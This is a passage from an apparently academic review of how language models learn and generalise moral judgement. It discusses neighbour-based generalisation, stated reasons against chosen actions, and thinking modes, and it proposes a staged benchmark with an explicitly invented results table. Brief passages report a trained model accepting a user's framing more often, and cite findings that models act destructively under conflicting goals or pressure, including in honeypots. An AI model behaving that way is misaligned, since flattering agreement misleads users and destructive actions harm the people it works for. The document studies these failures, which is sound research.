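The evidence comes from a single model size and one run of each version. The loss on fables is only 3.1 points, and each fable has just one accepted moral, which readers might dispute. The model scored its own acceptance of framing, although scores from a larger judge model also increased. Like An and Du, the team had no version that answered without reasoning. They also trained a version in which the training signal reached the private chain of thought, which the main run had shielded. That version produced longer chains of thought about the advice posts but accepted the writer's framing even more often.

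### Whether new cases need familiar neighbours

Neither experiment shows whether a model judges a new case by identifying the principle at stake or by giving the answer that went with the most similar training case. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, concluding that a model judges a new situation correctly only if it has learned very similar ones.

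They think the difficulty is that situations with the same moral content can have almost nothing else in common. In their data, throwing a child out of his own birthday party and hiding a marijuana habit from one's mother have the same label, defiance of authority. A language model learns mainly which words occur in similar contexts, and these two sentences share hardly any words. When the team trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, to assign such labels, it did far better on its training cases than on new ones, and adding training cases helped little or not at all. In sentiment analysis, the task of telling positive text from negative, by contrast, more training cases brought accuracy on new text close to 100%.

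They then studied Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B after supervised fine-tuning on moral judgements. For each test situation, they drew a random sample of training situations and ranked them by how similar the model's internal state was for the two situations and how well the model had learned the training situation. In 97% to nearly 100% of the test situations, the model gave a higher probability to the answers of the more similar half of the sample than to those of the less similar half, compared with 50% expected by chance.

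That is strong evidence that similar situations get similar answers, but weaker evidence for the word "only". The check measures which answer the model favours, regardless of whether it is right. The internal states also come from the model after training, so two situations may have similar internal states because the model has learned to judge them alike. A model that had learned a principle could produce the same pattern. Showing that new cases depend on familiar neighbours would require removing those neighbours from the training data and checking whether accuracy falls, which Liu and colleagues didn't do.

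One result suggests that an intermediate step can make the model less dependent on training cases that resemble the test case. When the model first had to name the moral value at stake, such as fairness or loyalty, its answers matched the reference judgements better, and the training cases that supported its answers were less similar to the test case.

The group's follow-up, *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), makes the comparison that MoralReason lacks. The researchers trained three models to judge whether a chatbot's reply was morally acceptable, unacceptable or neither. One version learned from answers alone and another from general step-by-step explanations. A third learned a fixed sequence: name the action, predict its consequences, relate them to moral values, and work out the reply's attitude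 to them. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out cases after training on 10,000 examples.

| Model | Bare answers | General steps | Moral steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 49.8 | 65.2 | 71.8 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 20.5 | 65.3 | 74.8 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 43.8 | 62.8 | 72.0 |

Written reasoning steps helped every model, and steps designed for moral questions helped more. The middle model scored 20.5%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, so answer format probably exaggerates the gain over answers without steps, as it did on MMLU-Pro. Answer format is less likely to explain the difference of 7 to 10 points between the two kinds of steps.

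These cases were again held out from the same collection, and the team kept only those on which all annotators agreed. The experiment therefore supports written steps only for clear cases of a familiar kind. More than doubling the training data did not steadily improve results. The team thinks this may be because the extra examples added few new kinds of situation.

### Stated reasons and chosen actions

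A model can also give a good moral argument and then choose an action that doesn't fit it. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. They sorted the reasons by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Most adults reason at stage 4, which is based on law and social order, but 86% of the models' answers were at stages 5 and 6.

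The models' reasons and actions mostly matched. Some models, however, often gave high-minded reasons for choices that the team considered typical of Kohlberg's lower stages of moral development. This mismatch was largest in mid-sized models such as Llama 4 Scout and smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking. Reasoning training, model size or both may explain the difference. The measure is also questionable because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and people can defend the same action with reasons from any stage.

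*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a model with itself. The model first judges an action as an outside observer, then chooses what to do as the agent in the same scenario. If the two differ, the model has acted against its own judgement. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between judgement and action widens sharply when models act on their own, and that models that score well on tests of moral judgement can still act destructively under conflicting goals or social pressure. A high alignment score on two-option dilemmas would therefore be poor evidence of how a model would behave in a honeypot.

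### Switching thinking on

Some commercial models let users switch extended reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare the two modes without changing the model's weights. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models in both modes, three times each. The models also had to name the ethical theory behind their verdict. The table shows how often the majority answer changed between modes.

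| Model | Verdict changed (%) | Named theory changed (%) | Average thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 9 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 11 | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 10 | 532 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 | 19 | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9 | 15 | 2,639 |

Thinking changed the stated theory more often than the verdict in every model. Some of these changes are noise, since across three repetitions in the same mode, verdicts varied on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and the stated theory on 4 to 22. The models also thought for very different lengths. Claude's 33 tokens are only a sentence or two, so its result is weak evidence of what longer thinking would do.

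On the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed when answering without thinking, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten with thinking. Madur treats this as only suggestive. The rise may also be partly due to chance, because scenarios chosen for disagreement will tend to show more agreement when tested again. Similarly, the 79 unanimous scenarios could only stay unanimous or become divided, and four became divided. Agreement over all the scenarios hardly changed.

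Thinking may have made some models more even-handed. Madur wrote ten scenarios in three versions each, which differed only in details such as a person's nationality or religion. DeepSeek's verdict depended on these details in three of the ten scenarios without thinking and in one with thinking. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two scenarios to one, and Claude and Gemini each stayed at one.

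## A test that separates new moral cases from familiar ones

Most of these experiments tested models on held-out dilemmas from the training collection, which can't show whether a model has learned a principle or only patterns specific to that collection. A better test would move in stages to cases less like the training ones and compare several kinds of training at each stage. In the design proposed below, the paired cases, most of the test sets and the statistics have published precedents, while the ranking of duties, the combination of training runs and the results table are new.

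### What counts as a correct answer

The simplest standard is agreement with people. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) used this standard in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* for ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. They wanted clear cases, so they threw out scenarios on which annotators disagreed. The longer stories came from a Reddit forum whose users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, and the team kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

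But a majority can be wrong, and another group's majority may disagree. The ETHICS labels come from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and annotators in India matched 93.9% of them on the everyday-morality test. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is, and that researchers should say whose values they are measuring.

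Disagreement among annotators also distorts scores. Suppose that a share e of the labels is wrong, or records one annotator's minority view, and that these errors are unrelated to the model's own. On a two-option test, a model with true accuracy a then scores

$$\text{observed accuracy} = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

With e = 20%, models with true accuracies of 80% and 90% score 68% and 74%. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 6, so detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many cases. Dropping contested cases avoids this problem, but the remaining cases are the ones that least require weighing one duty against another. Hendrycks and colleagues kept about 1,000 contested stories as a separate set, and the models they tested were poor at distinguishing these from the clear ones.

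Another standard is sensitivity to morally relevant facts. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues object that most tests point out the relevant facts in advance and check only the verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) instead scores the considerations that a model raises.

Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* and found that the wording of such criteria matters a great deal. They divide moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its own marking criteria, they covered 89% of the content of the human-written criteria, but its ordinary answers scored only 71% on the same cases. They then had GPT-5.4 find and reword criteria that were too specific, which changed 44% of the criteria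 and raised the mean score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

They conclude that models reason better about morality than the original scores suggested. However, the rewording raised scores by 18 points, more than the 12 points that had separated the best model from the worst. Afterwards, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and the best model scored 91.8. Nearly every model now meets the criteria, so they can't show much about the effect of training.

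Fidelity to a stated principle suits a test of generalisation better, because the question is whether the training carries over, not whether the model is good. Somebody has to interpret the principle, though, as Claude did for An and Du's three ethical theories. A principle that leaves little to interpret reduces this problem, especially if five people apply it independently and the test keeps only the cases on which at least four agree. A model could also apply a bad principle faithfully, so a high score would not mean that the principle is right.

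A suitable principle would be a strict ranking of five modest duties: protecting a confidence, keeping a promise, telling the truth, following an organisation's rules, and sparing someone's feelings. In every case two duties conflict, and the correct action satisfies the higher one. Few people would accept this ranking without exceptions, but it gives every case a definite answer. Researchers could train a second set of models on the reverse ranking. If those models give the reverse answers, the training must have taught them the ranking, because opinions from pretraining can't explain both results.

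Even when test cases have definite answers, a model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. A roadmap for evaluating moral competence, published in *Nature* in 2026, addresses this problem. According to UAB, one author's university, the roadmap explains why current tests don't prove moral competence and calls for evidence of how and why a model responds as it does. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, similarly criticise the focus on matching human judgements. A test of verdicts can't fully show how and why a model responds as it does, but changing one fact at a time can rule out some bad reasons.

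### Five test sets, from near to far

All training cases would come from one source, take place among friends or at work, and involve duties ranked next to each other. The five test sets change these conditions in different ways.

| Test set | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | Only the case | Another conflict between telling the truth and following a club's rules |
| Rewording | The wording or the narrator | A training-type case retold in the third person |
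| New setting | The social setting | The same two duties in a government office |
| Unseen conflict | The pair of duties | A promise against an organisation's rules |
| Another field | The subject | A lawyer who has promised an interview that would reveal a client's secret |

The dataset in Shi's *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) is the nearest precedent for these splits. It has 720 training examples, 240 validation and 240 test examples from the same sources, 32 hand-written items with new phrasings, and 220 legal items. Half of the questions are about whether an action is acceptable under a rule, and half are about whether it is acceptable given its effects. Shi used the dataset to study whether models represent the two kinds of question differently, so the study's classifiers identify the kind of question, not the right answer.

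Their results show why a test from the same source as the training data isn't enough. Two classifiers that used only word counts scored 100% on the ordinary test and 50% and 44% on the new phrasings, where guessing would score 50%. They had learned the template, for example that "Given the social rule that" introduces a question about rules. A classifier trained on a language model's internal activity also scored 100% on the ordinary test, but 59% on the new phrasings. With 32 items, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 74%, so that score could also be due to chance.

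A test that rewords moral dilemmas also needs to measure how often a model's verdict changes when the wording stays the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) edited 2,939 dilemmas from Reddit and gave them to four models. Small edits, such as a change of weather, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. That is little more than noise, because the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of dilemmas even when the text was unchanged. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. The test should therefore repeat the original wording several times and report the results for small edits separately from those for changes in point of view.

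Verdicts are a better measure here than lists of morally relevant features. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that irrelevant emotional text shifted moral judgements by 30% or more in some cases. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) added the same kind of text to the start of their own cases and found that eight models still named much the same morally relevant features. Both results can be true because a model can name the same features but weigh them differently.

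That second study's benchmark, MORPH-1K, is a useful model for testing new settings. Kilov and colleagues combined 50 types of moral concern with four social settings: personal, professional, institutional, and dealings with outsiders. Nearly all of the 200 combinations have five cases each. The study only tested existing models, but researchers could use a similar grid to train a model on two settings and test it on the other two with the same types of moral concern.

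The unseen conflict is the closest equivalent to combining familiar steps in a new order. A shop assistant has promised to keep the last coat for a customer until six, but the shop's rules say that it goes to the first person who pays. Under the ranking, the assistant should keep the coat. In the training conflicts, confidences outrank promises, promises outrank truth-telling, truth-telling outranks organisations' rules, and rules outrank feelings. Promises and rules have each won one kind of conflict and lost one, so the record of wins doesn't favour either. The model has to combine the comparison of promises with truth-telling and the comparison of truth-telling with rules. For this to work, the written reasons used in training must compare only the two duties at hand, without stating the whole ranking. Shi's dataset also contains conflicts, but only ten pairs in which the rule and the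 consequences support opposite answers.

Legal cases are the furthest from the training data and the hardest to score. Shi's legal items mostly concern what a contract implies, and Shi doesn't use them in the reported results. A model could fail a legal case because it doesn't know the law, or because it gives the legally correct answer when the ranking requires a different one. Each case should therefore state the relevant law, and that law should permit both actions.

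The ETHICS benchmark also has a hard test set, but its cases were chosen for difficulty rather than novelty. *Ethic-BERT* (2025) reports that the developers ran two small language models on the candidate cases and kept those with the largest errors. BERT-base, a close relative of those two models, averaged 51.6% on the ordinary test set but only 24.0% on the hard one, which is about what guessing would give. GPT-3, a much larger model of a different design, fell only from 39.3% to 32.3%. Part of the difficulty therefore seems specific to models like those used to choose the cases, although GPT-3 also differed from BERT-base in not being fine-tuned on ETHICS.

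This kind of filtering also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are mislabelled and a model judges 85% of all cases correctly. Scored against the labels, the model fails about 142 of the 950 correctly labelled cases and 42 of the 50 mislabelled ones. If the developers keep only the failures, mislabelled cases make up 23% of the new set instead of 5%. A hard set can be a useful addition if people recheck the labels and the filtering model is unrelated to the models under test, but its cases still come from the familiar source.

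### Near-duplicates and paired cases

A test case isn't new if the training set contains the same story with different names. The usual remedy is to convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and remove test cases whose embeddings are too similar to those of training cases. In Zhu and Lazar's data, this measure of similarity missed a third of the 5,181 pairs of marking criteria that a language model judged to make the same or nearly the same moral point. Those pairs scored below 0.70, the threshold they used for treating two criteria as the same.

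The embedding should therefore be used only to find the ten training cases most similar to each test case. A person or a separate model would then compare them with the test case and check whether the same duties conflict for the same reason. The test can also report accuracy by similarity to the nearest training case. If accuracy falls steeply as that similarity falls, the model probably depends on similar training cases, as Liu and colleagues suspected. Retraining a copy of the model without those cases would show whether it does.

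Some near-duplicates are valuable if both versions stay in the test set. In a relevant pair, changing one fact reverses the correct answer. For example, if the customer rings to say she no longer wants the coat, the promise lapses and the shop's rule applies. In an irrelevant pair, the change doesn't affect the answer, as when the coat is replaced with a lamp.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, used relevant pairs to test older models. They changed a few words in 30 short scenarios and compared ratings of the two versions on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). People rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.6 and one to release rightfully convicted prisoners at −1.35. GPT-4o-mini rated them at 3.86 and 3.81. Across all the scenarios, the changes shifted human ratings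 by an average of 2.20 points and the model's by 0.42. Some of the changed scenarios were bizarre, such as one in which a man stops his wife from "leaving earth", and current models may do much better. The method is still useful, because the models had looked almost identical to people when only the original scenarios were compared.

A relevant pair should count as correct only if both answers are right. A model that overlooks the changed fact gives the same answer twice, so it gets half of the cases right but none of the pairs. Hendrycks and colleagues scored parts of ETHICS this way. In the justice tasks, a model had to classify all four related statements correctly to earn any credit, which guessing achieves 6.25% of the time. The test also needs irrelevant pairs, because a model that changes its answer after every edit would look sensitive on relevant pairs.

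People have to confirm which changes are relevant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers check 100 altered dilemmas. Both found that every dilemma kept its central conflict, and 94% passed every check.

### The training runs to compare

Training four versions of the same base model would separate the effect of written reasoning from the effect of the training method. Two learn by SFT, one from answers alone and one from answers with reasons. The other two are rewarded for the correct action, one answering at once and one writing its reasoning first. If written reasoning helps with both methods, the benefit doesn't depend on which one is used.

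All four versions should train on the same cases. The SFT examples should include several different sets of reasons per case, because Hou and colleagues found that much of the apparent advantage of reward training came from the larger amount of text. In a reward run where the model answers at once and chooses the right action 95% of the time, all eight attempts will agree in about two thirds of cases, and those cases give GRPO no training signal. The developers should check that each reward run still has enough cases with both right and wrong attempts.

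Each trained model should take the test twice, once answering at once and once after reasoning. Otherwise we can't tell whether a model does better because it learned from reasons in training or because it writes them out during the test. The rest of the prompt must stay the same, since Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time between structured prompts that differed in details such as whether the verdict or the explanation came first.

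Three further comparisons guard against false gains. The first is the untrained model, which gives the starting score. The second is a model trained on the same cases and answer format but with shuffled labels. Its training answers no longer follow the ranking, so any improvement must come from something else. The third is a reasoning version of the shuffled model, in which the written reasons have to support the shuffled answer, or they would reveal the correct one. Ideally, SFT and reward training would each have a shuffled version, since random rewards alone raised some models' mathematics scores.

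The last comparison is a program that always picks the first option. In An and Du's dataset, it would match between 58.5% and 74.7% of the labels, depending on the theory. Putting the correct action first in exactly half of the cases sets the program's score at 50%. The two options should stay in the same order within a pair, so that the program gets no relevant pair right.

### Comparing models at equal familiar accuracy

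The results should give familiar and unfamiliar accuracy separately, because the gap alone can mislead. A model that has learned the familiar cases better will often do better on unfamiliar ones too, so it also helps to compare models at the same familiar accuracy. Effective robustness, which *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced, does this:

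$$\rho = \text{unfamiliar accuracy} - \beta(\text{familiar accuracy})$$

Here β is the accuracy on unfamiliar cases predicted from a trend across ordinary models. Researchers usually fit this trend as a straight line after converting each accuracy x to log(x/(1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) applies the measure to language models, with fully fine-tuned models as the baseline.

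For the moral test, the baseline could come from checkpoints saved during SFT on bare answers, which give familiar and unfamiliar scores for the same model as it learns. The baseline and the tested model should train on the same cases because a single familiar test can mislead when models learned from different data, as *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* explains. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) notes that a model can have a positive ρ and still score poorly on unfamiliar data, so the tested model should also beat the untrained model's unfamiliar score.

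Researchers should choose the final checkpoint of every run using a third set of cases, not used for training or testing. An and Du chose theirs using the test dilemmas. With 50 cases, picking the best of ten equally good checkpoints would inflate the score by about 11 points on average if their errors were independent. Successive checkpoints make many of the same errors, so the real inflation is smaller. The third set should come from the familiar source, because choosing checkpoints on unfamiliar cases would tune the model to the shift being tested.

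### How many cases the test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas. The 95% margin for an accuracy p on n independent cases is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 50% on 50 dilemmas, the 95% margin of error is 13.9 percentage points. A model that scores 60% might therefore have a true accuracy from about 46% to 74%.

Comparing two models takes more cases, because both scores are uncertain. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ and accept a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. When each model answers its own set of cases, each set needs

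$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{\delta^2}$$

When both models' rates are near 50%, the numerator is about 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. For a 5-point difference, δ² is 0.05² = 0.0025, so the test needs about 1,570 cases for each model.

Giving both models the same cases reduces the number needed. Only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong show a difference between them, and McNemar's test compares how many of these each model gets right. If one model alone is right on 12.5% of cases and the other alone on 7.5%, the difference is again 5 points, but about 620 shared cases are enough. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this test and for the sample-size calculation.

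Rewordings of a dilemma don't count as extra cases. If a model always gives the same answer to four versions of a dilemma, 500 dilemmas in four versions are still only 500 observations. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the margin of error on one reading test three times as wide. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by estimating the margin from repeated resampling of whole questions, with all their paraphrases, instead of single paraphrases. Repeated answers from one model don't add cases either. They reduce the noise in its score on each case, but not the uncertainty from testing only some of the possible cases.

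Four trained models form six pairs, so five test sets give 30 comparisons, and one or two of these would appear significant at the 5% level even if no real differences existed. When Chandrahas corrected for all 36 comparisons among nine models on MMLU, a test with about 14,000 questions, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were no longer significant. The researchers should name their main comparison in advance and correct the others for multiple comparisons. They should also train each version at least three times, because adding test cases doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

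### An invented set of results

The numbers in this table are invented. They stand for averages over three training runs, with 1,600 cases in each test set and 1,600 relevant pairs. Each pair has a case from the familiar source and an edited version with the opposite answer. The models trained with reasons write their reasoning before they answer, and the others answer immediately. All scores are percentages.

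| Model | Same source | Rewording | New setting | Unseen conflict | Law | Relevant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first option | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Untrained | 56 | 55 | 55 | 47 | 52 | 28 |
| Shuffled labels | 62 | 61 | 61 | 52 | 58 | 34 |
| SFT, answers only | 90 | 84 | 72 | 51 | 60 | 40 |
| SFT, with reasons | 88 | 85 | 79 | 60 | 66 | 62 |
| Reward, answers only | 84 | 80 | 70 | 52 | 60 | 44 |
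| Reward, with reasoning | 84 | 82 | 78 | 61 | 67 | 63 |

The first row shows that the options are balanced. The margin of error on a single score near 50% is about 2.4 points, so the untrained model does slightly better than this baseline on most sets. Its 47% on unseen conflicts is below chance, which suggests that the grading program couldn't read some of its answers.

The model trained on shuffled labels scores 5 or 6 points higher than the untrained model on every set, although it could not learn the ranking from those labels. The improvement probably comes from learning to answer in the expected form. This model is therefore a better baseline than the untrained one for judging the other trained models.

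SFT on answers scores highest on familiar cases, so it would rank first on an ordinary held-out test. Some of what it learns carries over to new settings, where it scores 11 points higher than training on shuffled labels. But it gains nothing on unseen conflicts, and its 2-point gain on law is within the margin of about 3.4 points for a difference between two separate samples. In relevant pairs, where a changed fact reverses the answer, it gets both answers right only 40% of the time. Since it solves about 90% of the original cases, it must often miss the changed fact.

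SFT with reasons scores 2 points lower than answers-only SFT on familiar cases and 7 points higher in new settings. Suppose earlier checkpoints of the answers-only model scored 70% on familiar cases and 64% in new settings, and the final one scored 90% and 72%. The fitted trend then predicts 71% in new settings for a model that scores 88% on familiar cases. The model trained with reasons scores 79%, so its effective robustness is 8 points. It also does much better on relevant pairs, which means it responds to the changed facts more often.

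The model trained with reward on answers alone scores 70% in new settings, against 72% for SFT on answers. It scores 84% on familiar cases, and at that level the trend predicts 69% in new settings, so it does about as well as an SFT model that had learned the familiar cases equally well. These results show no sign of an advantage from reward itself.

Reward with reasoning scores 78% in new settings, 9 points above the same prediction. It scores within a point of SFT with reasons in new settings, on unseen conflicts and on law, so the benefit there comes from the reasoning rather than the reward. Neither model has mastered the ranking. A score of 61% on unseen conflicts is what a model would get by applying the ranking in only 22% of them and guessing in the rest. The models trained on the reverse ranking should reach a similar score when judged by their own labels. If they stayed near 50%,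 opinions the base model already had would explain part of the apparent success.
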